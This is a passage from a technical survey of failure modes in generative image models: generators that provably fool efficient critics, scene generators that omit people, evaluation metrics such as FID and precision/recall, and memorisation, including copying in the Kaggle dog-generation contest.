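Counting people instead of pictures gives much lower figures. Boddeti and colleagues estimated how many identities a generator can produce before a face recogniser begins to confuse them. For StyleGAN3, a later model, the upper limit was 1.43 million if the recogniser wrongly matches 0.1% of pairs of different people, about 18,000 at an error rate of 1%, and 562 at 10%. These figures therefore reflect the recogniser's strictness as much as the generator's capacity. The survey *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) concludes only that generators' capacity for new identities is "not unlimited".

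None of this overturns the theory, and the 2026 textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* still presents the same trade-off between rich and weak discriminators. Some current work looks for repetition on a smaller scale. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) points out that the usual remedies reward variety across the whole output. A generator can satisfy them and still turn many neighbouring random inputs into nearly the same image.

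## A generator whose output looks random to every efficient critic

The collapsed generator in Arora and colleagues' proof needs more parameters than the critic it fools, so a larger critic could catch it. In *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) constructed a generator with a fixed number of layers that fools critics that can be far deeper and larger than it is, even though its output is far from the real data in Wasserstein distance. The proof compares exact averages over the two distributions and allows the best critic of any feasible size, so the failure doesn't come from too little data or failed training. The result depends on an unproved assumption from cryptography.

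### A hidden product

Take two fair random bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each +1 or −1, and add their product $x_3 = x_1x_2$ as a third. Compare this with three independent fair bits.

| Feature | Average, third bit is the product | Average, independent bits |
|---|---|---|
| Any single bit | 0 | 0 |
| Any product of two bits | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | 0 |

The pairs average zero because, for instance, $x_1x_3 = x_1^2x_2 = x_2$, which is a fair bit. A critic that uses only single bits and pairs therefore measures a distance of zero, although the generator produces only four of the eight possible strings. A critic that also uses the triple product detects the difference, because $x_1x_2x_3$ is always 1 for the generator but averages zero for uniformly random strings.

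A critic can still find the telltale product in a longer string. Suppose 199 of 200 bits are independent and the last is the product of a secret subset of the others. A critic could never try all $2^{199}$ subsets, but it can solve for the right one. If we write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, products become sums modulo 2, and each sample gives one linear equation about which bits are in the subset. With a little over 200 samples, Gaussian elimination recovers the subset. A generator that relies on hidden structure therefore needs structure that no fast method can find.

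### Stretching a short seed

A *pseudorandom generator* is a fixed function $G$ that turns $m$ random bits, the *seed*, into a longer string of $d$ bits that no efficient test can tell from $d$ independent fair bits. Formally, every efficient test $A$ must satisfy

$$\left| P[A(G(s)) = 1] - P[A(y) = 1] \right| \le \text{negl}(m)$$

where $s$ is a random seed and $y$ a truly random string. "Efficient" means that the size of the test, as a logic circuit, grows no faster than some fixed power of $m$ (polynomial size). The bound $\text{negl}(m)$ must shrink faster than one over any such power.

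The output is far from random. With 50 seed bits and 200 output bits, $G$ can produce at most $2^{50}$ strings, about $10^{15}$ of the $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ possible. More than 99% of all 200-bit strings differ from every output in more than 40 positions, so the Wasserstein distance is large. A critic with unlimited time could list the outputs and check a string against the list, but the list doubles in length with every extra seed bit.

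Oded Goldreich proposed a very simple candidate. For each output bit, choose $k$ positions in the seed at random, and apply the same function $P$ to the bits found there. Both the choice of positions and the function $P$, called the *predicate*, are public. Chen and colleagues used a popular predicate on five bits:

$$P(u_1, u_2, u_3, v_1, v_2) = u_1 u_2 u_3 \min(v_1, v_2)$$

where the last factor is 1 if $v_1$ and $v_2$ are both 1, and −1 otherwise.

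The last factor is there to defeat elimination. Without it, each output would be a product of three seed bits, and any 51 outputs from a 50-bit seed would include a group whose product is always 1. With it, the three-bit products in such a group still cancel, but each output leaves behind a factor that averages −½. The product of a group of $s$ outputs then averages only about $2^{-s}$ in size, which is too small to detect with any feasible number of samples when the group is large.

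### From bits to images

Chen and colleagues assume that there is a *local* pseudorandom generator, in which each output bit depends on a constant number $k$ of seed bits, with at least $m^c$ outputs for some $c > 1$. Locality matters because a small network with a moderate slope can compute any function of $k$ bits. If the generator were an arbitrary circuit, translating it into a network of similar depth could make the slope grow exponentially with depth. The generator would then belong to a more powerful class than its critics, and its ability to fool them would not be surprising.

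The assumption is about logic circuits that answer yes or no, but a GAN's critic outputs a number. Suppose a polynomial-size network had a noticeably different average score on $G$'s output than on random bits. Then for some threshold $t$, its score would exceed $t$ noticeably more often on one than on the other. A polynomial-size circuit can check whether the score exceeds $t$, so it could distinguish the two, which contradicts the assumption.

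To get continuous outputs, the construction groups the bits and treats each group as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. With $n$ digits, truly random bits would give a number within $2^{-n}$ of uniform. The numbers then go into a network $H$ that produces the real distribution when its inputs are uniform. If some critic could tell the result from real data, attaching the digit-conversion step and $H$ to the front of that critic would give a network, still of polynomial size, that distinguishes $G$'s bits from random ones.

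The last change converts the input to bits, since GANs usually start from Gaussian numbers. A steep ramp sends every number above a tiny threshold to +1 and every number below minus that threshold to −1. Only the rare numbers in between come out as values between −1 and +1.

The output stays far from the target as long as the target is *diverse*, meaning that no distribution on $2^m$ points comes close to it. Diversity is a mild condition, and Chen and colleagues proved that it holds for uniform noise in a box and for the output of random networks whose layers widen. In each case $H$ itself would be a perfect generator, yet every efficient critic gives practically the same score to the generator whose output is far from the target.

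Bai and colleagues guarantee that a small critic distance implies a small Wasserstein distance, but only when different inputs give different outputs. The guarantee does not apply here because the ramp sends nearly all inputs to the same two values.

### An experiment with trained discriminators

Chen and colleagues built Goldreich's generator with 50 seed bits, 200 outputs and the five-bit predicate. They trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers of 200 units, to tell its output from random bits. On test data, the loss of all four stayed above that of a discriminator that always answers ½, so none had learned anything useful.

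This is weaker support for the theorem than it seems. The 200 outputs form 19,900 pairs, and there are 19,600 ways to choose three seed bits from 50, so with random wiring about one pair of outputs should share the same three bits in the product part of the predicate. Those bits cancel when the two outputs are multiplied, and the result averages at least ¼, whereas the product of two random bits would average 0. By a similar count, about 13 groups of four outputs should have a product that averages roughly 1/16. A small network can multiply four bits, and a few thousand samples are enough to detect an average of 1/16.

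A successful small critic almost certainly existed, but training failed to find it. The theorem is safe from this attack because such small groups disappear as the seed grows, provided the number of outputs stays well below $m^{1.5}$. The experiment is better evidence that ordinary training fails to find hidden products, even those of only a few bits.

### Why nobody can prove that a generator passes

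Chen and colleagues showed that it would be extraordinarily hard to prove, without the assumption, that some generator fools even weak critics. If somebody constructed a generator with about $m \log m$ outputs and proved that no network of constant depth, moderate slope and slightly more than linear size could distinguish them from uniform noise, that would imply $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$, a long-standing conjecture. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with threshold gates, which check whether a weighted sum exceeds some value. $\mathsf{NC}^1$ allows only simple gates with two inputs, but its circuits can have logarithmic depth.

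The link is a function $h$ that outputs 1 on any string the generator can produce and −1 on all others. On an even mix of generated and random strings, computing $h$ is almost the same task as telling the two kinds apart, because a random string is hardly ever a possible output. Proving that small circuits can't tell them apart therefore also proves that they can't compute $h$. Such lower bounds are rare. When Chen and colleagues wrote, the best one for threshold circuits of any constant depth was barely above linear and had not improved in over two decades.

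AI systems have since proved several famous lower bounds. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that $\mathsf{VP} \neq \mathsf{VNP}$, which means that algebraic circuits (those built from additions and multiplications) need more than polynomial size to compute a polynomial called the permanent. But Lance Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists the company's results up to 7 October, also has no heading for a separation of $\mathsf{TC}^0$ from $\mathsf{NC}^1$.

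### The assumption after a year of AI cryptanalysis

The claim that local pseudorandom generators exist is stronger than P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, a critic could quickly determine whether any seed produces a given string, so no pseudorandom generator would be secure. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis lowered it. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of the variables satisfies a list of constraints on three variables each, takes exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time for $k$-SAT, the same problem with $k$ variables per constraint, as roughly $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, where $n$ is the total number of variables.

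This bears directly on Goldreich's generator, because finding the seed is a $k$-SAT problem. With the five-bit predicate, each output bit rules out 16 of the 32 settings of its five seed bits, and each excluded setting is one constraint. The new algorithm can therefore recover a seed in less than exponential time. That is still far more than polynomial time, and the assumption only excludes polynomial-size critics. *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (2025) lists earlier subexponential attacks on local generators, along with a proof that three seed bits per output are too few. In the generator's favour, Chen and colleagues cite proofs that several broad families of algorithms, including linear-algebraic attacks, cannot break it.

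The best-known AI-assisted attacks of 2026 had other targets. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on the signature scheme HAWK and on a shortened version of the cipher AES. Naskrecki (2026) reports in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* failures in eight published constructions, each in how the designers had built on an assumption rather than in the assumption itself. Four papers that Anthropic released on 30 November concern lattices, a different source of hard problems. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one presents a quantum attack that poses no immediate threat and the other three support the security of lattice schemes.

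Unpublished results are harder to judge. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was virtually certain that the labs were holding back major cryptographic findings, though much less sure what they were. Chowdhary (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic*, reported that the labs confirmed on 5 December that unreleased models had found weaknesses in internet cryptography. Those weaknesses are unlikely to concern only local generators and not deployed systems. Still, confidence in any unproved hardness assumption should probably be lower than in 2022.

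### When passing every test is enough

Even if the assumption is true, the theorem shows only that deceptive generators exist. Chen and colleagues think ordinary GAN training is quite unlikely to produce one, and suggest that training may steer generators away from them. They seem right that it is unlikely to happen by accident, because the critic scores $H$ and its imitation alike, so its scores don't favor the imitation. But the construction is explicit, so somebody who wanted such a generator could build it by hand.

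Chen and colleagues also raise the possibility that the theorem sets too high a standard. If no polynomial-time algorithm can tell generated data from real data, the generated data should be good enough for people and for any practical application. Suppose a company trains a medical classifier on a thousand generated scans, and it is noticeably less accurate than one trained on real scans. Then training a classifier and measuring its accuracy is an efficient test that distinguishes the two sources. This test uses a thousand samples, but if we swap the real scans for generated ones one at a time, at least one swap must account for at least a thousandth of the difference in accuracy, and a critic that sees only a single sample could detect that swap.

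Ordinary software already works this way. An image generator's random numbers usually come from a short seed and a fixed formula. A cryptanalyst could break many of these formulas, but nobody thinks that makes the images worse.

The argument holds only if the output passes *every* efficient test, which is a much stronger condition than passing the discriminator the generator trained against. Because of the link to circuit lower bounds, nobody can currently certify this for any generator, a difficulty Chen and colleagues acknowledge. What counts as "efficient" also depends on scale. A 50-bit seed gives no protection against someone with a large computer, because 40 million outputs would probably contain an exact repeat. With a 256-bit seed, the same test would need about $4 \times 10^{38}$ outputs.

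It also fails for a user who knows something the critic did not. Anyone who has the seed can run $G$ and check that its output matches the string. If the string serves as an encryption key, whoever ran the generator and kept the seed can read the messages, even though the key would pass every test its owner could run. Part of the seed may be enough, because someone who knows all but 20 of its bits has only about a million possibilities to try.

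## Scene generators that leave out people

Ordinary training also produces generators with large gaps in their output. Bau, Zhu and colleagues examined GANs trained on photographs of bedrooms and churches in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019). The generated scenes were of high average quality but contained fewer people than the photographs.

### Counting objects by their pixels

Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network to assign each pixel in 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images to one of 336 object classes. They counted the pixels in each class for each image, then computed the means and covariances of these counts. They call the results *Generated Image Segmentation Statistics*. Comparing each class's mean in real and generated images shows which objects a generator neglects.

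They summarised the differences in one number, the *Fréchet segmentation distance*, which uses the FID formula with pixel counts in place of Inception features. In the table below, WGAN-GP is a Wasserstein GAN with a penalty on the critic's slope, Progressive GAN starts with tiny images and adds layers for finer detail, and StyleGAN is Progressive GAN's successor.

| Compared with real bedrooms | Fréchet segmentation distance |
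|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| A second sample of real bedrooms | 5.57 |

WGAN-GP drew too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN got these right but still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people. A Progressive GAN trained on images of churches underrepresented people, cars and fences.

A low pixel count for people could mean that the generator leaves people out, or that it draws them so badly that the segmentation network labels them as something else. Both would lower the count, so Bau and colleagues needed a second method to distinguish them.

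### Searching for a photograph inside a generator

We can't reliably test whether a generator draws people well by searching for its closest match to a photograph with a person in it. The search looks for the random input $z$ whose output $G(z)$ is closest to the photograph. On a Progressive GAN with 15 layers, it failed even when the target was an image that the same generator had produced. A smudge where the person was could therefore come from a failed search, so it wouldn't show that the generator draws people badly.

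Bau and colleagues made the problem easier by splitting the generator into early layers $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and a block of later layers $G_f$:

$$G(z) = G_f(g_n(\cdots g_1(z)))$$

They then searched for numbers $r$ to feed into $G_f$ directly, a method they call *layer inversion*. Whatever $G$ can produce, $G_f$ can produce too, because one can set $r$ to the output of the early layers. So if no $r$ makes $G_f$ draw a certain fence, no $z$ makes $G$ draw it either. (The reverse doesn't hold. $G_f$ may draw things that the early layers never call for.)

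Bau and colleagues ran the search in two stages. First, they trained a separate small network to undo each layer, and joined these networks into one that estimates $z$ from an image. Then, starting from that estimate, they slightly adjusted the outputs of the early layers until the final image matched the photograph as closely as possible. On images from the generator itself, the reconstructions were over 99% accurate.

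In the reconstructions of photographs, the large human figures disappeared. The scenes looked as if nobody had been there, with no distorted people or patches of noise. The parallel bars of a fence vanished in the same way.

The argument about $G$ and $G_f$ is logically valid, but it applies only if the search would have found any suitable $r$. The evidence for that comes from generated images, and photographs may be harder to match. The search also penalises large adjustments, so it could miss an $r$ far from its starting point. Still, a method that reproduces generated images almost perfectly is unlikely to omit only people and fences by accident, especially as the segmentation statistics show a shortage of the same objects.

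### Why leaving people out is cheap

A discriminator that scores one image at a time has little basis for rejecting an image of a church without people, since many real photographs of churches have no people in them. The generator's error is that it produces such images too often.

Suppose a fifth of real church photographs contain people. One generator never draws people but is otherwise perfect. Another draws people in a fifth of its images, always badly, and its empty churches are perfect. The ideal discriminator, $D^* = p_{\text{real}}/(p_{\text{real}} + p_{\text{gen}})$, gives these scores:

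| Generator | Score of an empty church | Score of a generated image with people | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves people out | 0.8/(0.8 + 1) = 0.44 | (none generated) | 0.075 |
| Draws people badly | 0.8/(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.5 | 0 | 0.139 |

The ideal discriminator detects the omission. It scores empty churches 0.44 rather than 0.5 because the generator makes too many of them. But every empty church gets the same 0.44, so no small change to one of them raises its score. Real photographs with people score 1, but the generator learns only from the scores of its own images, and none of those contain people. If it begins to draw people, its first attempts will probably be bad and score 0. By the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a generator that draws people badly is almost twice as far from the distribution of real photographs as one that leaves them out.

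A trained discriminator varies more smoothly than the ideal one, so it may give a half-drawn figure a higher score than the ideal one would. It may also fail to mark down empty churches at all. If only one photograph in fifty contains people, the ideal discriminator gives an empty church 0.495, which is hard to distinguish from 0.5.

Bau and colleagues asked why the church generator leaves out people but not fountains, which are rarer in the photographs. The tradeoffs above suggest that difficulty matters more than frequency. People are presumably harder to draw than fountains, but this is a guess because the researchers did not measure difficulty.

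### Letting the critic see several images

*PacGAN* (2017) proposes a remedy called *packing*, in which the discriminator receives $m$ images at once and classifies the whole pack as real or generated. It shows that packing penalises omissions more than other faults of the same size. A third church generator, included for comparison, leaves nothing out but draws overcast skies in 70% of its images, compared with 50% of the photographs. The table gives the highest accuracy that any discriminator could reach on an even mix of real and generated packs.

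| Images per pack | People left out | Too many overcast skies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 68% | 62% |
| 4 | 80% | 67% |
| 10 | 95% | 74% |

The two faults are equally easy to detect in single images. In packs of ten, the missing people are nearly always obvious, because nine out of ten real packs contain at least one photograph with people. *PacGAN* proves that if the total variation distance (scaled from 0 to 1) is $\tau$ for single images, it is at most $1 - (1-\tau)^m$ for packs of $m$. The distance reaches that maximum when the generator leaves people out completely.

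Packing gives an ideal discriminator no new information. For independent images, the odds that a pack is real are the product of the odds for each image. *ComGAN* (2023) derives a similar result for one version of packing, where the best discriminator is a sum of single-image discriminators. Packing helps by turning a faint signal into one that an imperfect network can learn. One empty church with odds of 0.8 scores 0.44, close to the uninformative score of 0.5, while a pack of ten has odds of $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11, and scores 0.10.

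*PacGAN* reports that a standard GAN produced, on average, 79 of the 1,000 possible three-digit combinations in the StackedMNIST test. When the discriminator judged images in packs of two, the generator produced all 1,000 in each of ten runs. Packing enlarged only the discriminator's input layer, so extra capacity probably doesn't explain the improvement. On celebrity faces, with a small discriminator, every batch of 1,024 images from the standard GAN contained near-duplicates, compared with a third of batches after packing.

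The benefit of packing depends on the networks. When the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, packs of four reached only 667 combinations. Packing also leaves part of the incentive to omit people, because an ideal discriminator still gives a score of 0 to a pack containing one badly drawn person. The generator is therefore still penalized less for leaving people out than for drawing them badly.

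Salimans and colleagues had earlier proposed minibatch discrimination for a related problem, in which a generator's outputs start to look alike. A discriminator that scores the outputs separately pushes them all in the same direction and can't spread them apart, so minibatch discrimination adds a layer that compares images across the batch. Removing that layer lowered the Inception score, a measure of how recognisable and varied images are, more than removing the category labels did.

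Others had less success with minibatch discrimination. On StackedMNIST, *PacGAN* reports that a generator trained with it produced only 24.5 digit combinations, fewer than with no remedy, even though the added layer made the discriminator eleven times larger. With a different generator and discriminator, the count reached 837, about the same as with packing.

In *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) reduced the idea to one number. Their layer computes the standard deviation of each feature at each position across the batch, averages them, and gives the result to the discriminator. On faces, a distance between small patches of real and generated images fell from 8.07 to 7.04 with this layer, but rose to 9.84 with minibatch discrimination.

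This is the Progressive GAN that Bau and colleagues found was leaving out people, so its discriminator already had some information about the whole batch. That information was probably too coarse, because people fill a small part of most scenes and their absence would hardly change an average over every feature and position. Karras and colleagues also tried richer statistics, but these did not increase variation further.

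### Measuring realism and coverage separately

FID combines realism and variety in one score, so it can't show which of them is lacking. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) introduced separate measures. *Precision* is roughly the share of generated images that look real, and *recall* is the share of real images that the generator could have produced. With perfect measurement, the church generator that leaves out people would have 100% precision and 80% recall, and the one that draws people badly would have 80% for both.

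The original method compared the densities of real and generated images, and could assign low precision to a tight cluster of similar images. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) replaced it with a simpler test. They passed 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images through an image classifier and drew a sphere around each image's features, just large enough to reach its third-nearest neighbour in the same set. Precision is the fraction of generated images inside at least one real image's sphere, and recall is the fraction of real images inside at least one generated image's sphere.

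Two versions of StyleGAN had almost the same FID but clearly different precision. One produced good faces with limited variety, while the other produced varied faces that were nearly all broken. BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet's thousand categories, had good FIDs but very low recall for lemons and broccoli. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also removed Karras and colleagues' batch-statistic layer from StyleGAN. Recall fell and precision rose, so the layer does increase variety, even if it doesn't bring back all the missing objects.

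*M3-Score* (2026) points out a flaw in recall, which can rise as a generator's variety falls. When the generator loses variety, its remaining images may lie further apart, so the spheres around them grow and may take in more real images. *Coverage* avoids this by drawing the spheres around real images and counting how many contain at least one generated image, so losing generated images cannot raise it.

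But a sphere counts as covered if it contains just one generated image. *CADMA* (2026) argues that such measures overestimate coverage because they ignore how many generated images fall in each region. In the church example, suppose a generator draws people half as often as it should, and each sphere reaches the fifth-nearest real photograph. With equal numbers of real and generated images, coverage should fall only from about 97% to 95.5%, which is too small a drop to suggest that half the people are missing.

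### Blind spots of the segmentation network

The segmentation network could show that people were missing because "person" is one of its 336 classes. It has no class for some other features, such as architectural style, so the pixel counts alone could not have shown that the church generator also lost some styles of building, even where it kept the overall shape. Layer inversion did show this. The Fréchet segmentation distance also uses only means and covariances, so, like FID, it cannot detect any difference that leaves these unchanged.

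A longer list of concepts helps find what generators leave out. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, extracted 32,000 concepts automatically from the features of DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. They compared 10,000 captioned photographs with images that four text-to-image models generated from the same captions. Concepts were more often underrepresented than overrepresented, and the problem was worst for rare ones. The missing concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, which few people would have thought to check for.

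Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis will also miss any concept that DINOv2 represents poorly. Using several detectors reduces this risk. *LatentDiff* (2026) tested two methods for describing what a set of images lacks and found that a combination of the two matched the true omissions 23% more closely.

### Coverage in current image generators

Text-to-image models have become much better at following prompts since 2022, but their coverage has often got worse. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used 13 open models from 2022 to 2025 to generate training sets for 200 ImageNet categories, with only the category name as the prompt. They trained a classifier on each set and tested it on real photographs. Accuracy was 45.5% with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and 9.9% with images from Qwen-Image (2025), compared with 73% for a classifier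 trained on real photographs.

The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's output was right 97.9% of the time on new images from Qwen-Image, so it had learned its training set well, but that set was too narrow. Many of the models that performed poorly clustered their images around a few real ones and left the others uncovered. Fine texture had also become less realistic, so low coverage is only part of the explanation. Prompting with detailed captions of real photographs improved coverage considerably, so users who know to ask for the missing variety can get some of it.

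Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, measured how much a model's outputs vary for a given category or caption. Generators trained on ImageNet categories, and others trained on captioned MS-COCO photographs, varied less than their training data. Wu and Farnia found a similar gap in language models. An adversarial critic can't be the only cause of missing variety, because the models Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested are diffusion models, which don't need a discriminator.

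People also notice the sameness when they look at several images together. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) had human judges assess variety in one named attribute at a time, such as the colour of apples. The judges therefore know what to compare, but they don't examine variation that nobody thought to name.

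## Generators that copy their training images

A generator that copies its training photographs gets a better FID, because a random selection of those photographs has nearly the same feature means and covariances as the full set. Leaving people out of the generated images, by contrast, worsens the FID, although the score doesn't show what is wrong.

Comparing a generator's images with held-out photographs does little to reveal copying, because the held-out photographs come from the same source as the training images and have similar statistics. In *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020) scored the CIFAR-10 training set as if a generator had produced it, and scored a GAN alongside it.

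| Images scored | FID against training images | FID against test images |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a GAN | 38.6 | 38.6 |
| The training set itself | 0.51 | 5.63 |

A generator can beat a well-trained GAN on FID by copying only part of the training set. On small ImageNet photographs, 1,024 memorised images were enough. The covariance matrix of 1,024 points has rank at most 1,023, so the copies don't vary along more than half of the 2,048 dimensions of Inception's feature space. FID evidently penalises this lack of variation less than it penalises the imperfections in a GAN's images.

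### The dog contest

In 2019 Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, offered prizes for generating pictures of dogs. Bai, Raffel and Lin (2021), in *On Training Sample Memorization*, describe what happened. Contestants received 20,579 dog photographs from ImageNet and submitted programs, each of which had nine hours on one graphics processor to train a generator and produce 10,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. The programs had no internet access, so they could not fetch pretrained networks or extra photographs. The top five teams won $2,000 each. In two months, 924 teams made 11,192 submissions. (The organisers' earlier abstract, *Dog Image Generation Competition on Kaggle* (2019), gives over 37,000, presumably by a different way of counting.)

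The organisers expected contestants to copy, so they multiplied FID by a penalty and called the result the *Memorization-Informed Fréchet Inception Distance* (MiFID):

$$\text{MiFID} = m_\tau \cdot \text{FID}, \qquad m_\tau = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{s + \epsilon} & \text{if } s < \tau \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $s$ is the *memorisation distance*, the average distance from a generated image to its nearest training image:

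$$s = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j} \bigl( 1 - |\cos(g_i, t_j)| \bigr)$$

The $g_i$ are the feature vectors of the $N$ generated images, and the $t_j$ are those of the training images. Their cosine similarity, $\cos(g_i, t_j)$, is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. If the threshold $\tau$ were 0.2, an entry with $s = 0.1$ would have its FID multiplied by ten, while an entry with $s = 0.21$ would keep its FID unchanged.

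That jump gives a copier an incentive to change the copies just enough to get past $\tau$. Some contestants did this with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. They fed in the training photographs and submitted the slightly degraded reconstructions.

During the contest, a public leaderboard showed scores computed with Inception and the training photographs. The final ranking used NASNet, another ImageNet classifier, and added dog photographs that contestants had not seen. The organisers picked NASNet because it best separated copiers from honest entries in a sample they had roughly labelled, and they set $\tau$ after submissions closed.

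They also read the code of the top 1,000 submissions and found other ways of copying. The crudest programs cropped, blended or added noise to the training photographs. Others trained a network to output a particular photograph for each input, which is ordinary supervised learning with no discriminator.

The most elaborate was the "memorization GAN", which had a generator and a discriminator like any other GAN. But its discriminator first trained on the training photographs alone, so it learned only to recognise them. The program then froze the discriminator and trained the generator to satisfy it, with a separate input code for each photograph. These entries scored near the top, and the organisers banned them after a long debate.

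MiFID cut the reviewing work to about a fifth, but people still had to review entries. Some copies differed enough from the originals to escape the penalty, and some legitimate entries were penalised, so their teams had to appeal. Recognising a memorization GAN required someone who could read the training code and knew how a GAN normally trains.

### Whether the honest entries copied too

Among the 500 legitimate entries the organisers examined, the correlation between FID and memorisation distance was above 0.95 on both leaderboards. The entries with the best FIDs were also the closest to the training photographs. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that unintentional memorisation is serious and possibly widespread.

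Better modelling alone could produce much of that correlation. Suppose no entry copies its training images, and each entry's only fault is that it shifts the features of all its images by the same vector of length $e$. Its FID is then $e^2$. If a new photograph typically lies at distance $b$ from its nearest training photograph, a shifted image lies at a squared distance of about $b^2 + e^2$, because in high dimensions the shift is usually nearly perpendicular to the line between the two photographs. Under this approximation, FID and squared distance are perfectly correlated. (For vectors of length 1, the cosine distance in MiFID is half the squared distance, so the same holds.) Real generators have messier faults, but the organisers computed both quantities from the same network's features, so any fault that changes those features tends to raise both.

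Bai and colleagues acknowledge that some correlation is expected. Their better argument is that it stayed high among the top 100 entries, where people could barely see differences in quality. But FID can reflect differences that people can't see, so this doesn't settle whether copying explains the correlation. They report no control measuring each entry's distance to dog photographs that contestants never had. If that distance tracked FID just as closely, copying would not be the explanation.

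Other evidence on copying is mixed. *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* (2018) found that two early GANs scored almost the same against training and validation images, even with only 2,000 training images, and that GANs had difficulty memorising even 50. Nine hours of training might well produce little copying, therefore.

On the other hand, some of the contest's organisers found in a follow-up, *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022), that BigGAN's images were closer to its CIFAR-10 training set than new photographs were. They sorted the generated images by distance to the nearest training image. Closer images looked better over the whole range, but quality did not visibly differ within the closest fifth. They then retrained BigGAN, skipping any generator update based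 on an image closer to the training set than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.13, the output moved away from the training images without worsening FID, so at least some of BigGAN's closeness to its training set was unrelated to quality.

A generator trained this way might learn to produce images that differ from the training images only according to the one network that measures distance. Bai, Hsieh and colleagues checked for this with several held-out critics, and the improvement persisted under all of them. These critics were all ImageNet classifiers, though, so they may be insensitive to some of the same changes in an image.

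### A different feature network gives a different ranking

The organisers also compared how the two leaderboards ranked the entries by FID. The rank correlation was high, at 0.93, across all 1,675 submissions chosen for final scoring. But the top 500 legitimate entries moved an average of 94.7 places between the two rankings, and only one entry was in the top five of both.

If 500 entries were ordered randomly twice, each entry's position would differ by about 167 places on average, so the observed shift is more than half of what chance would give. The high overall correlation probably comes from easy comparisons, such as those between copiers and poor generators.

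Bai and colleagues attribute the shift to the change of network, but the private leaderboard also used additional photographs, so some of the shift may come from those. Their practical conclusion holds either way. Papers often claimed a new state of the art based on an FID improvement of less than 5%, and changing how FID is computed can easily reverse a ranking that close.

The contest can't show which network ranked the entries better. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) had over 1,000 people judge whether images were real or generated, using output from 41 generators. Outside CIFAR-10, Fréchet distances based on Inception features had no strong correlation with how often people mistook generated images for real ones. People generally found diffusion models more realistic than GANs, but the Inception-based distances favoured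 GANs. Replacing Inception with DINOv2 removed most of the disagreement. This is stronger evidence against Inception than the contest provides because it compares the distances with human judgments, though those judgments cover only realism, not variety or copying.

### A discriminator that recognised its training images

FID is a frozen critic, but an adaptive one can also come to favour training images. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, tested BigGAN's discriminator on real photographs from ImageNet. It classified over 98% of the training images correctly, but only 50 to 55% of the validation images, which were not used in training.

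Brock and colleagues concluded that the discriminator had memorised the training set. They did not consider this a defect, because a discriminator's purpose is to give the generator a useful signal, not to generalise. They also compared a number of generated images with their nearest training images, found by pixels and by the features of two classifiers. The images were visibly different, so the generator did not seem to be simply copying.

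They described 50 to 55% as no better than random guessing, but every validation image is real. A discriminator that accepted its training photographs and rejected everything else would score 0%, and one that had learned what makes a photograph realistic would score close to 100%. In *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?*, an online discussion of the result, one participant asked why the figure was not near 0%, and suggested that the discriminator's answers are close to meaningless on images unlike those it trained on. Another guessed that it learns a fuzzy region around each training photograph and shrinks that region as the generator closes in. (If the figure had included an equal number of generated images, all correctly rejected, then 50% would be exactly what a pure memoriser scores. But Brock and colleagues describe testing on ImageNet photographs only.)

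Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, provide evidence that the discriminator may have been partway between the two extremes. They trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of a collection of faces and followed the discriminator's scores. At first, real and generated images got similar scores. As training went on, the scores drifted apart, and held-out photographs began to score more and more like generated images. One of their measures of this overfitting is

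$$r_v = \frac{T - V}{T - G}$$

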